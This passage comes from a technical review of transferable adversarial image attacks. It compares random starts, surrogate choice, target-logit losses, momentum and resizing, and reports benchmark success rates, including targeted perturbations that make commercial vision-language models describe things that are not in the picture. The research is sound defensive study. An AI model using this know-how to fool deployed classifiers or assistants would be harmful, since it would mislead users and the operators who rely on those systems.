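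A targeted image counted as transferring if the chosen class was among the victim model's five most likely classes, which is easier than making it the top one. Even by this measure, targeted transfer was much lower than untargeted transfer for all the attacks. The targeted success rate used elsewhere requires the chosen class to be the top one, so it must have been the same or lower.

Mao and colleagues reported that targeted methods did worse than untargeted ones on the commercial services, by both targeted and untargeted measures. But their two targeted methods, L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner, minimise the size of the perturbation, and they ran PGD untargeted. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of targeting from the effect of perturbation size. Their targeted measure also took the "target" to be whatever class the surrogate gave the finished image, so an untargeted FGSM image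 could count as a targeted success even though no one had chosen a class.

### Does a random start help or hurt transfer?

Tramèr and colleagues compared one-step attacks with and without a random step before the gradient step. They used five ImageNet networks, two of them adversarially trained, and tested the images made on each network against the other four. Both attacks had a budget of 16/256, and the one with a random step used half of it for that step. The table shows averages of their published error rates.

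| Where the images were tried | No random step | Random step first |
|---|---|---|
| The network they were made on | 45.7% | 61.8% |
| Other networks, ordinary surrogate | 36.4% | 33.1% |
| Other networks, adversarially trained surrogate | 32.2% | 26.1% |

The random step made the attack stronger on the network used to create the images but weaker on every other network, lowering error rates by 0.5 to 9.7 points across all 20 pairs. These rates include mistakes that the networks make without an attack. The four victims with a published error rate on clean images average about 21%. Transferred images raised that average by 13.9 points without the random step and 9.6 points with it, so the random step cut the increase by nearly a third.

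This may be because random changes harm transfer directly, for example by disturbing a pattern that several networks respond to, or only because they leave less budget and fewer steps for more effective gradient updates.

This attack loses much of its budget. About half the pixel values end up unchanged, so the average movement in the useful direction is ε/2, the same as for FGSM with half the budget. If FGSM at 8/256 transferred just as badly, the lost budget would explain the whole drop. If it transferred better, the noise itself would be causing some of the drop. Both of Tramèr's transfer tables use 16/256 throughout, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

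Gubri and colleagues added random noise to the gradient at each of I-FGSM's 50 steps, which together could cover five times the perturbation budget. None of the noise levels they tried, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻², improved transfer. Adding noise to the surrogate's weights did help, raising success by 1.1 to 20.8 percentage points depending on the victim and the norm. Weight noise also changes the gradient, but in ways determined by the network's structure, whereas noise added directly to the gradient is independent for each pixel value.

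So random pixel noise doesn't appear to help an image transfer, even when the attack has many steps. This doesn't show that a random *start* does harm, because the noise in Gubri's test went into the gradients and the attack still began at the original image.

PGD differs from Tramèr's one-step attack because its later steps can correct a bad random start. Suppose the gradient's signs never change and the steps add up to exactly ε, as in Wang's benchmark. Every pixel value then reaches its limit without a random start, but with one, any value that begins on the wrong side of its original value falls short. The average final movement in the useful direction is then only 0.75ε. Taking twice as many steps of the same size lets every pixel value reach its limit from any start.

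If a random start hurts transfer only by using up some of the perturbation budget, it should hurt short attacks and make little difference to long ones. If the noise is harmful in itself, some loss should remain however long the attack runs. Varying the number of steps with and without a random start could distinguish these explanations. Targeted attacks usually run for many steps, 300 in Wang's benchmark, so the lost budget probably matters little for them. But Tramèr and Gubri both counted errors of any kind, so although Tramèr's images were aimed at the least likely class, the error rates don't show how often a victim model output that class.

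The competition's runner-up began its untargeted attack with a random perturbation and came within half a point of first place. But it also used seven networks and many other refinements, so we can't tell from its score whether the random perturbation helped.

Restarts are also less useful for transfer than for a white-box attack. The attacker can check which runs succeeded on the surrogate, but can't tell which of the successful images will fool the victim without access to it.

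### The pairing of surrogate and victim

Many adversarial images made on one network can fail to fool another with the same design. In Gubri's L∞ tests without momentum, 45.3% of images made on one ResNet-50 fooled a separately trained ResNet-50. The rate was 29.6% for the deeper ResNet-152, 16.6% for VGG-19 and 5.3% for Inception v3. All the attacks were untargeted, with a budget of 4/255, and used images that every victim model had originally classified correctly.

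Su and colleagues found a similar pattern with their much larger budgets. Untargeted I-FGSM images transferred almost perfectly between networks within the DenseNet, ResNet and VGG families, but often much less well between families. They suggest that someone could guess the design of a hidden model by trying images from several known networks and seeing which ones fool it.

Transfer isn't symmetrical either. Images made on VGG-16 often fooled Inception v2, but the reverse was much less common. VGG networks were the best surrogates overall for both targeted and untargeted attacks. Mao and colleagues found no surrogate that was best overall against the commercial services, where one of middling depth could beat both simpler and deeper ones. A surrogate that works well against familiar research networks may therefore have no advantage against a commercial system.

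These comparisons don't show which similarity matters, because networks from different families usually differ in several ways at once. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separated these differences in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* by training 60 detectors, networks that classify a picture of a face as real or manipulated. They trained one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They then attacked 2,000 manipulated pictures on each detector with a budget of 8/255 and tested the results on every other detector, giving 3,540 ordered pairs for each attack.

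One attack was a version of AutoAttack. The other minimised a margin loss averaged over small random rotations, shifts, scale changes and added noise, and required a lead beyond the decision threshold. The researchers measured the effect of a similarity by comparing pairs with and without it while holding the other relevant properties fixed.

| | AutoAttack | Margin loss with random transformations |
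|---|---|---|
| Average success on other detectors | 7.21% | 19.52% |
| Similarity with the largest effect | same network design | same pretraining |
| Increase in success from that similarity | 22.34 points | 21.25 points |

For the margin attack, sharing training data gave an increase of 19.03 points, almost as large as the increase from pretraining. The kind of similarity that matters most when choosing a surrogate therefore depends on the attack. The random transformations and the required lead may have made the margin attack less dependent on one network's design, though the study changed both at once.

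Averages over many surrogates can also hide how vulnerable a detector is. Mamede and colleagues counted a picture as fooling a detector if at least one adversarial version of it, made with either attack and any eligible surrogate, succeeded. They left out surrogates that had the same design as the detector or had trained on all its manipulated images. By this count, an average of 64.48% of pictures fooled a detector, far above the success rate for a typical pair of surrogate and detector. This is an upper estimate for an attacker who can make only one attempt and wouldn't know which surrogate to pick for each picture.

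These detectors have only two classes, so making one label a manipulated face "real" is both an untargeted and a targeted success. On ImageNet, each image has 999 wrong classes, and a well-matched surrogate could cause more errors in the victim model without making it predict the target class. The detector results therefore can't be read as targeted success rates for an ordinary image classifier.

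## Which changes to PGD help a chosen class transfer, and how far do they reach today?

Targeted images transfer far better when the attack runs for hundreds of steps, randomly resizes the image before computing gradients, and keeps raising the target logit after the surrogate already outputs the chosen class. Between some ordinary ImageNet networks, these changes raised the targeted transfer rate from almost zero to more than 70%. Adversarially trained networks still almost never output the chosen class. Related attacks can make commercial vision-language models describe things that aren't in the picture.

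### Twenty steps were not enough

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argued that researchers had underestimated targeted transfer because they usually stopped the attack after 20 steps or fewer. They ran I-FGSM with momentum, random resizing and smoothed gradients, using a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 16/255. They attacked 1,000 photographs from the development set of the 2017 competition, which assigns a target class to each image. The table shows the percentage of images that the victim model classified as the target class after 20, 100 and 300 steps.

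| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy, 20 | 100 | 300 | Target-logit, 20 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 | 39.4 | 42.6 | 29.3 | 63.3 | 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 | 27.3 | 30.4 | 24.0 | 55.7 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 9.4 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1 | 17.3 | 19.4 | 17.2 | 39.7 | 43.7 |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 11.2 |
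| Inception v3 → ResNet-50 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

The two losses' success rates from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 differ by 2.4 points after 20 steps and by 29.9 points after 300. Short runs can also reverse a ranking: with several surrogates similar in design to the victim, a more complicated loss called Po+Trip beat cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8% against 51.6%) but lost to it after 100 (84.4% against 87.7%).

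Twenty steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by 40 levels, more than the 32-level width of its allowed interval. The later steps therefore probably helped by finding a better pattern, not by using up the rest of the budget. Untargeted attacks levelled off much sooner, which may be why short runs had seemed sufficient. The longer attack is still fast, taking about three seconds per image for 300 steps on one GPU.

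Transfer depended on both the surrogate and the victim. Inception v3 was a difficult victim for every surrogate, and VGG-16 was a poor surrogate. Su and colleagues had found VGG networks to be the best surrogates for targeted attacks, but they used much larger perturbation budgets and counted an attack as successful if the target was among the victim's top five classes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ResNet and DenseNet make better surrogates because of their skip connections, which carry features past some of the layers.

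### Momentum, random resizing and smoothing

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running total of past ones:

g ← μ · g + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

x ← x − α · sign(g)

Dividing by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute slopes, gives every step's gradient the same weight. The factor μ controls how quickly old gradients fade. If a pixel's slope changes sign for a step or two, the running total usually keeps its sign, so the pixel's value keeps moving in the same direction.

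With random resizing, each step has a set probability of resizing the image by a random amount and padding it before the surrogate receives it. The attack then computes the gradient through this transformation, back to the original pixels. Because the position and scale vary, over many steps the attack builds up patterns that fool the surrogate at many positions and sizes, not just one. Such patterns are less likely to depend on the quirks of one network. Developers use random crops and shifts in training for the same reason.

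Smoothing replaces the gradient value at each pixel with a weighted average of the values around it. From a single gradient, this approximates the average over many slightly shifted copies of the image, because each copy has nearly the same gradient, just shifted. The blur stays the same at every step, whereas random resizing keeps changing.

Zhao and colleagues tested the three changes with cross-entropy, separately and together. Random resizing alone produced substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or smoothing alone hardly improved on the poor results of plain I-FGSM. All three together worked best. Momentum helped much more in the untargeted benchmark described earlier, possibly because using more of the budget can be enough to cause some error, even though it doesn't make the direction any less specific to the surrogate.

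For the runner-up in the 2017 competition, random changes of perspective instead ruined the targeted attack, even on the surrogates. Perspective changes differ from resizing, but the number of steps may also matter, because random transformations make each gradient noisier and the attack then needs more steps to settle on the target.

### Why the target-logit loss transfers better

Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage of the target-logit loss to the way the cross-entropy gradient vanishes as the target's probability pₜ approaches 1.

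This can't be the whole explanation, because the attack discards the size of the gradient twice, once in the momentum formula and again when it takes the sign. Dividing the cross-entropy gradient by 1 − pₜ leaves

−∇ₓzₜ + Σⱼ≠ₜ qⱼ ∇ₓzⱼ, where qⱼ = pⱼ / (1 − pₜ)

The weights qⱼ add up to 1 however confident the surrogate is, so each cross-entropy step is always split between raising the target logit and lowering the surrogate's highest other logits. The target-logit loss uses the whole step to raise the target logit.

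Lowering rival classes' logits is essential in a white-box attack but less useful for transfer, because the victim model may have different rivals. An attacker who can't see the victim's logits has a better chance of beating all the rivals by raising the target logit as far as possible. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues reported in a preprint of the study that the margin loss did 20% worse on average than the target-logit loss with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They suggested that suppressing other classes may limit how far the attack raises the target logit.

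Rounding may add to the problem. Once the target's lead is so large that pₜ rounds to exactly 1, cross-entropy no longer raises the target logit, although it can still lower the logits of other classes whose tiny probabilities remain above zero. This would help explain why cross-entropy gained only 3.2 points on DenseNet-121 between steps 100 and 300, while the target-logit loss gained 9.2.

### Using several surrogates

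An ensemble attack computes its gradient from several surrogates at once, by averaging their probabilities, logits or losses. A change that helps on several networks is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. When the surrogates included networks similar to the victim, cross-entropy and the target-logit loss both reached a success rate of about 88% after 100 steps. The target-logit loss did far better than cross-entropy when no surrogate shared the victim's design, although both did much better than with a single surrogate.

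The ensemble also made the attack workable with a smaller perturbation budget. Zhao and colleagues compared the target-logit attack with TTP, which trains a separate image generator for each target class on extra data. The table gives both attacks' targeted success rates on DenseNet-121.

| Surrogate | Budget | TTP | Target-logit attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16/255 | 79.6% | 75.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 37.5% | 44.5% |
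| Four ResNets | 16/255 | 92.9% | 99.4% |
| Four ResNets | 8/255 | 63.2% | 92.6% |

Halving the perturbation budget lowered the target-logit attack's success rate by 31.4 points with one surrogate but only 6.8 points with four. Adversarial images made on a ResNet fool this victim model fairly easily, so these rates are probably close to the best case.

The attack was much less successful on a commercial service. Zhao and colleagues used images made on four different kinds of network and got Google Cloud Vision to return the target for 18 of 100 photographs, compared with seven for cross-entropy. This was by a generous criterion, since the target or a class with a similar meaning could appear anywhere in a list of up to ten labels. The correct class disappeared from the list for 51 of the photographs.

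### Near and distant targets

The choice of target class affects both transfer and white-box attacks. Zhao and colleagues ranked the classes by the probability the network assigned them for the original image, then targeted classes at different ranks.

| Rank of the target | Cross-entropy | Target-logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 81.3% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 75.0% |
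| 500th | 43.1% | 71.0% |
| 1,000th | 25.1% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy did better than the target-logit loss only when the target was the class ranked second. The target's main rival is then usually the correct class on both the surrogate and the victim, so lowering that class's logit on the surrogate, as cross-entropy does, also helps on the victim. For lower-ranked targets, the victim's main rivals are harder to predict, and the target-logit loss succeeded more than twice as often as cross-entropy for the least likely class.

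When the size of the perturbations was not limited, they began to look like the target class. Zhao and colleagues infer that targeted transfer relies on meaningful features that different networks share, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed by disturbing features that people wouldn't notice. This would also explain why targeted transfer takes more steps, since the attack has to produce something that another network recognises as the target class.

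### Targeted transfer in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran newer targeted attacks for 300 steps with a budget of 16/255. The table shows how often other networks assigned the chosen class to images made on a ResNet-50. The last column gives the average rate across all seven ordinary victim networks, excluding the surrogate.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained network | Seven ordinary victims |
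|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-logit loss | 22.8% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 10.5% | 0.1% | 14.6% |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 54.2% | 46.9% | 21.6% | 46.0% | 0.2% | 47.6% |
| Everywhere | 64.2% | 44.5% | 23.0% | 54.7% | 0.2% | 54.0% |
| L2T | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% | 0.2% | 77.6% |

Clean Feature Mixup mixes the surrogate's internal features for the adversarial image with those of unaltered images, so the perturbation has to produce the target class despite varied interference. The Everywhere attack, from 2025, divides the image into small regions and optimises all of them towards the target. It does this because networks can rely on different parts of the image to recognise the target class, so a pattern in one place may fool the surrogate but not the victim.

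L2T learns during the attack which image transformations to apply. In Wang and colleagues' table, it does better than Everywhere on every ordinary victim model, although they describe Everywhere as the best transformation-based attack. L2T is an untargeted method, so this result is also an exception to their conclusion that methods designed for targeted attacks generally do better than untargeted ones.

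The benchmark may understate the target-logit attack. In the benchmark, the attack reached the target on only 57.2% of images on its own surrogate, whereas in Zhao's experiments it was essentially perfect there. On VGG-16, it reached 22.8%, compared with Zhao's 62.7%. The benchmark may have used different ResNet-50 weights, because Wang and colleagues recommend an updated version that they describe as more robust. Whatever the cause, the gap between the first row and the others isn't a fair measure of progress since 2020.

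M3D also worked well. It trains a generator to fool two classifiers while reducing the disagreement between them, and it averaged 61.9% on the seven networks other than ResNet-50. SASD-WS retrains the surrogate to flatten its loss surface, then rescales its weights to imitate an ensemble of copies with some weights removed. It reached 18.3% on ViT and 41.8% on Swin, while the plain ensemble of four convolutional networks stayed below 1% on both. That ensemble used momentum without random resizing, so its failure fits Zhao's finding that resizing is the ingredient that matters, although Zhao didn't test transformers.

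None of the four attacks in the table made the adversarially trained network output the chosen class on more than 0.2% of images. Purifying images with DiffPure before classifying them was almost as effective a defense, with L2T succeeding on only 2.9%. OPS, which is not in the table, has a listed rate of 45.2% on the adversarially trained network. That rate probably counts any error, not just outputs of the chosen class, because it is close to the network's error rate under untargeted attacks.

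### Do adversarially trained surrogates help?

Adversarially trained networks respond less to faint, meaningless patterns, so an attack on one has to use patterns that other networks may also respond to. Researchers found in 2021 that targeted attacks transferred much better when they were computed on slightly robust surrogates, trained on very small perturbations. These attacks transferred better even to transformers and to CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions.

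A larger study covers only untargeted attacks. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 network designs and compared them with ordinary versions. To test transfer, they used four small networks of each kind as surrogates and eight larger ones of each kind as victims. They made the images with a momentum attack, at a budget of 16/255, that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph. The table gives the victims' accuracy on 2,000 altered images, so lower figures mean better transfer.

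| Surrogate | Adversarially trained victims | Ordinary victims |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The robust surrogates did better against both kinds of victim, by 34.9 points against other robust networks but only 6.3 against ordinary ones. Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images, which could lower their accuracy in both rows but can't explain the difference between the rows, because the victims were the same. The pattern also held when convolutional surrogates attacked transformers and when transformer surrogates attacked convolutional networks.

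Tramèr and colleagues had found that adversarially trained surrogates transferred slightly worse than ordinary ones. But they had trained those surrogates only on one-step attacks, which didn't make them truly robust, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Awad and colleagues warn that releasing more robust networks could give attackers better surrogates. For targeted attacks, the open question is whether these surrogates can make a robust victim model predict a chosen class. The attacks in the 2026 benchmark almost always failed to do this.

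### When the target is a description

A vision-language model passes a picture through an image encoder, which turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding, and then writes text based on that embedding. The model has no fixed list of classes, so the attacker usually chooses a target picture and makes the altered image's embedding resemble the target's:

L = −cos(f(x + δ), f(x_target))

Here f is a surrogate encoder, often a version of CLIP, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. Only the loss has changed, so the attack still takes small steps and brings the perturbation back within the budget after each one.

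M-Attack, one of the most effective attacks of this type, matches a random crop of the image with a random crop of the target at every step. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* found that this random cropping makes the gradients unstable. Vision transformers cut an image into a fixed grid of patches, so a slight shift changes the contents of every patch. Gradients from two crops that shared 60% of their area had a cosine similarity below 0.1, so successive steps moved in almost unrelated directions.

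The improved version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of ten crops at each step. If the gradients have variance σ² and the crop-specific parts have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of an average over K crops is at most

σ²/K + (K − 1)ρσ²/K

With ten unrelated crops, it falls to a tenth. The attack also uses momentum and adds two pictures similar to the target as extra goals. With four surrogates and 300 steps, it needs about 12,000 gradient computations per image, compared with 300 for Zhao's attack on one surrogate.

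### Results on commercial models

M-Attack-V2's main test used 100 pairs of pictures and a budget of 16/255. The researchers asked each victim model to describe the altered image, and a language model scored how closely that description matched a description of the target picture. A score of at least 0.3 out of 1 counted as a success. The last column shows how often the description covered all the keywords people had chosen for the target.

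| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, all keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 48% |

AttackVLM, an older method that matches whole pictures, never got above 3% on these models. Adding two surrogates of other types raised M-Attack-V2 to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. Visual reasoning gave little protection. GPT-o3, an earlier reasoning model, sometimes detected suspicious marks in the picture but still described the target, and the attack succeeded on 98% of images.

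Small differences between these rates mean little. With 100 pairs, chance can move a rate near 60% by about ten points in either direction, and the victim models' answers also vary. The same paper reports success rates of 76%, 72% and 58% for the full attack on GPT-6 Luna in different experiments.

A single perturbation can also work on many images. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used CLIP to make such universal perturbations. Their targeted success rate was 80% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% on GPT-4 and 54% on GPT-4o. But 28% of Claude's answers named both the original object and the target. If the 80% and 28% are both shares of all answers, some of these mixed answers must have counted as successes, since the two add up to more than 100%. GPT-4o detected the attack in 24% of cases.

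### What counts as the right description?

Unlike a class label, a description can match the target to any degree, so an attack's success rate depends on the threshold for counting a match. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) shows how much that threshold matters. Its attack, VISTA, covers parts of the image with grey patches, checks how a vision-language model's answers change, and concentrates the perturbation where covering the image changed the answers most. The version in the table queried the victim model 121 times per image, so it isn't a pure transfer attack.

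| Victim | Score of at least 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 45% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 59% | 40% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 11% | 7% |

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports success rates of 0.3% to 15% for several attacks on commercial models at a threshold of 0.9. The images and descriptions were the same in every column.

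Human judgments give the lenient threshold some support. Three annotators read 300 answers to images from the VISTA version that never queries the victim, without seeing the automatic decisions. Their majority verdict agreed with the 0.3 threshold 93.7% of the time, and they counted 77.7% of the attacks as successful, compared with 79.3% for the judge. So a reported rate of 97% means that the model nearly always described roughly the right thing, though not necessarily as it would have described the target itself. A threshold of 0.8 or 0.9 may be too strict, because two accurate descriptions of one picture can differ considerably. Scoring repeated descriptions of the unaltered target would show what a perfect attack could achieve.

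Rates from different papers are even harder to compare. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that M-Attack's targeted success rate averages 14.1% on four open models, compared with 42.6% for its untargeted form. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested M-Attack on the same four models and found targeted rates that average 58.8%. The threshold can't be the only reason for the gap, since the average similarity scores also differ, at about 0.20 and 0.50. The pictures, the judge and the reference descriptions could all contribute.

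The choice of judge can bias the results. In the M-Attack-V2 study, GPT-6.1 Sol was both the judge and one of the victims, so it scored its own descriptions. Attacks succeeded against it at almost the same rate as against GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that any bias was small. A comparison of attacks within one study, with the same judge throughout, is more reliable than any single rate.

### Where the attacks still fail

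Smaller budgets sharply reduce success on commercial models. The table gives VISTA's results at the 0.3 threshold.

| Victim | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11% | 46% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 5% or less | 70% |

M-Attack-V2 shows a similar decline, reaching 44% to 51% on the GPT-6 models at 8/255 but no more than 20% at 4/255. The highest published rates therefore come from a budget at which viewers in the M-Attack-V2 study flagged 42% of the altered images.

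Success on one model also doesn't reliably predict success on another. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that M-Attack succeeded on 96% of images against GPT-5 but only 9% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The version of VISTA that never queries the victim reached 64% on the same Claude model, so much of the model's apparent resistance was specific to one style of attack. Newer models aren't always harder to fool. M-Attack reached 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, although that result comes from a different study with a different judge.

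Targeted attacks may also transfer more easily when the original and target pictures are alike. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) found that the two pictures were more alike in successful attacks than in failed ones on all 12 models it tested. The differences were small and the study didn't vary similarity deliberately, so this doesn't prove that similar pairs are easier, but Zhao's results for near and distant classes make it plausible.

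Defences can be added to the image encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when LLaVA, an open model, used the standard CLIP encoder, attackers could make it produce a chosen caption almost 100% of the time. FARE, an earlier robust version of CLIP, resisted attacks at small perturbation budgets, but most succeeded at 8/255. The study's own encoders suppressed the targeted captions, and LLaVA still described ordinary pictures well.
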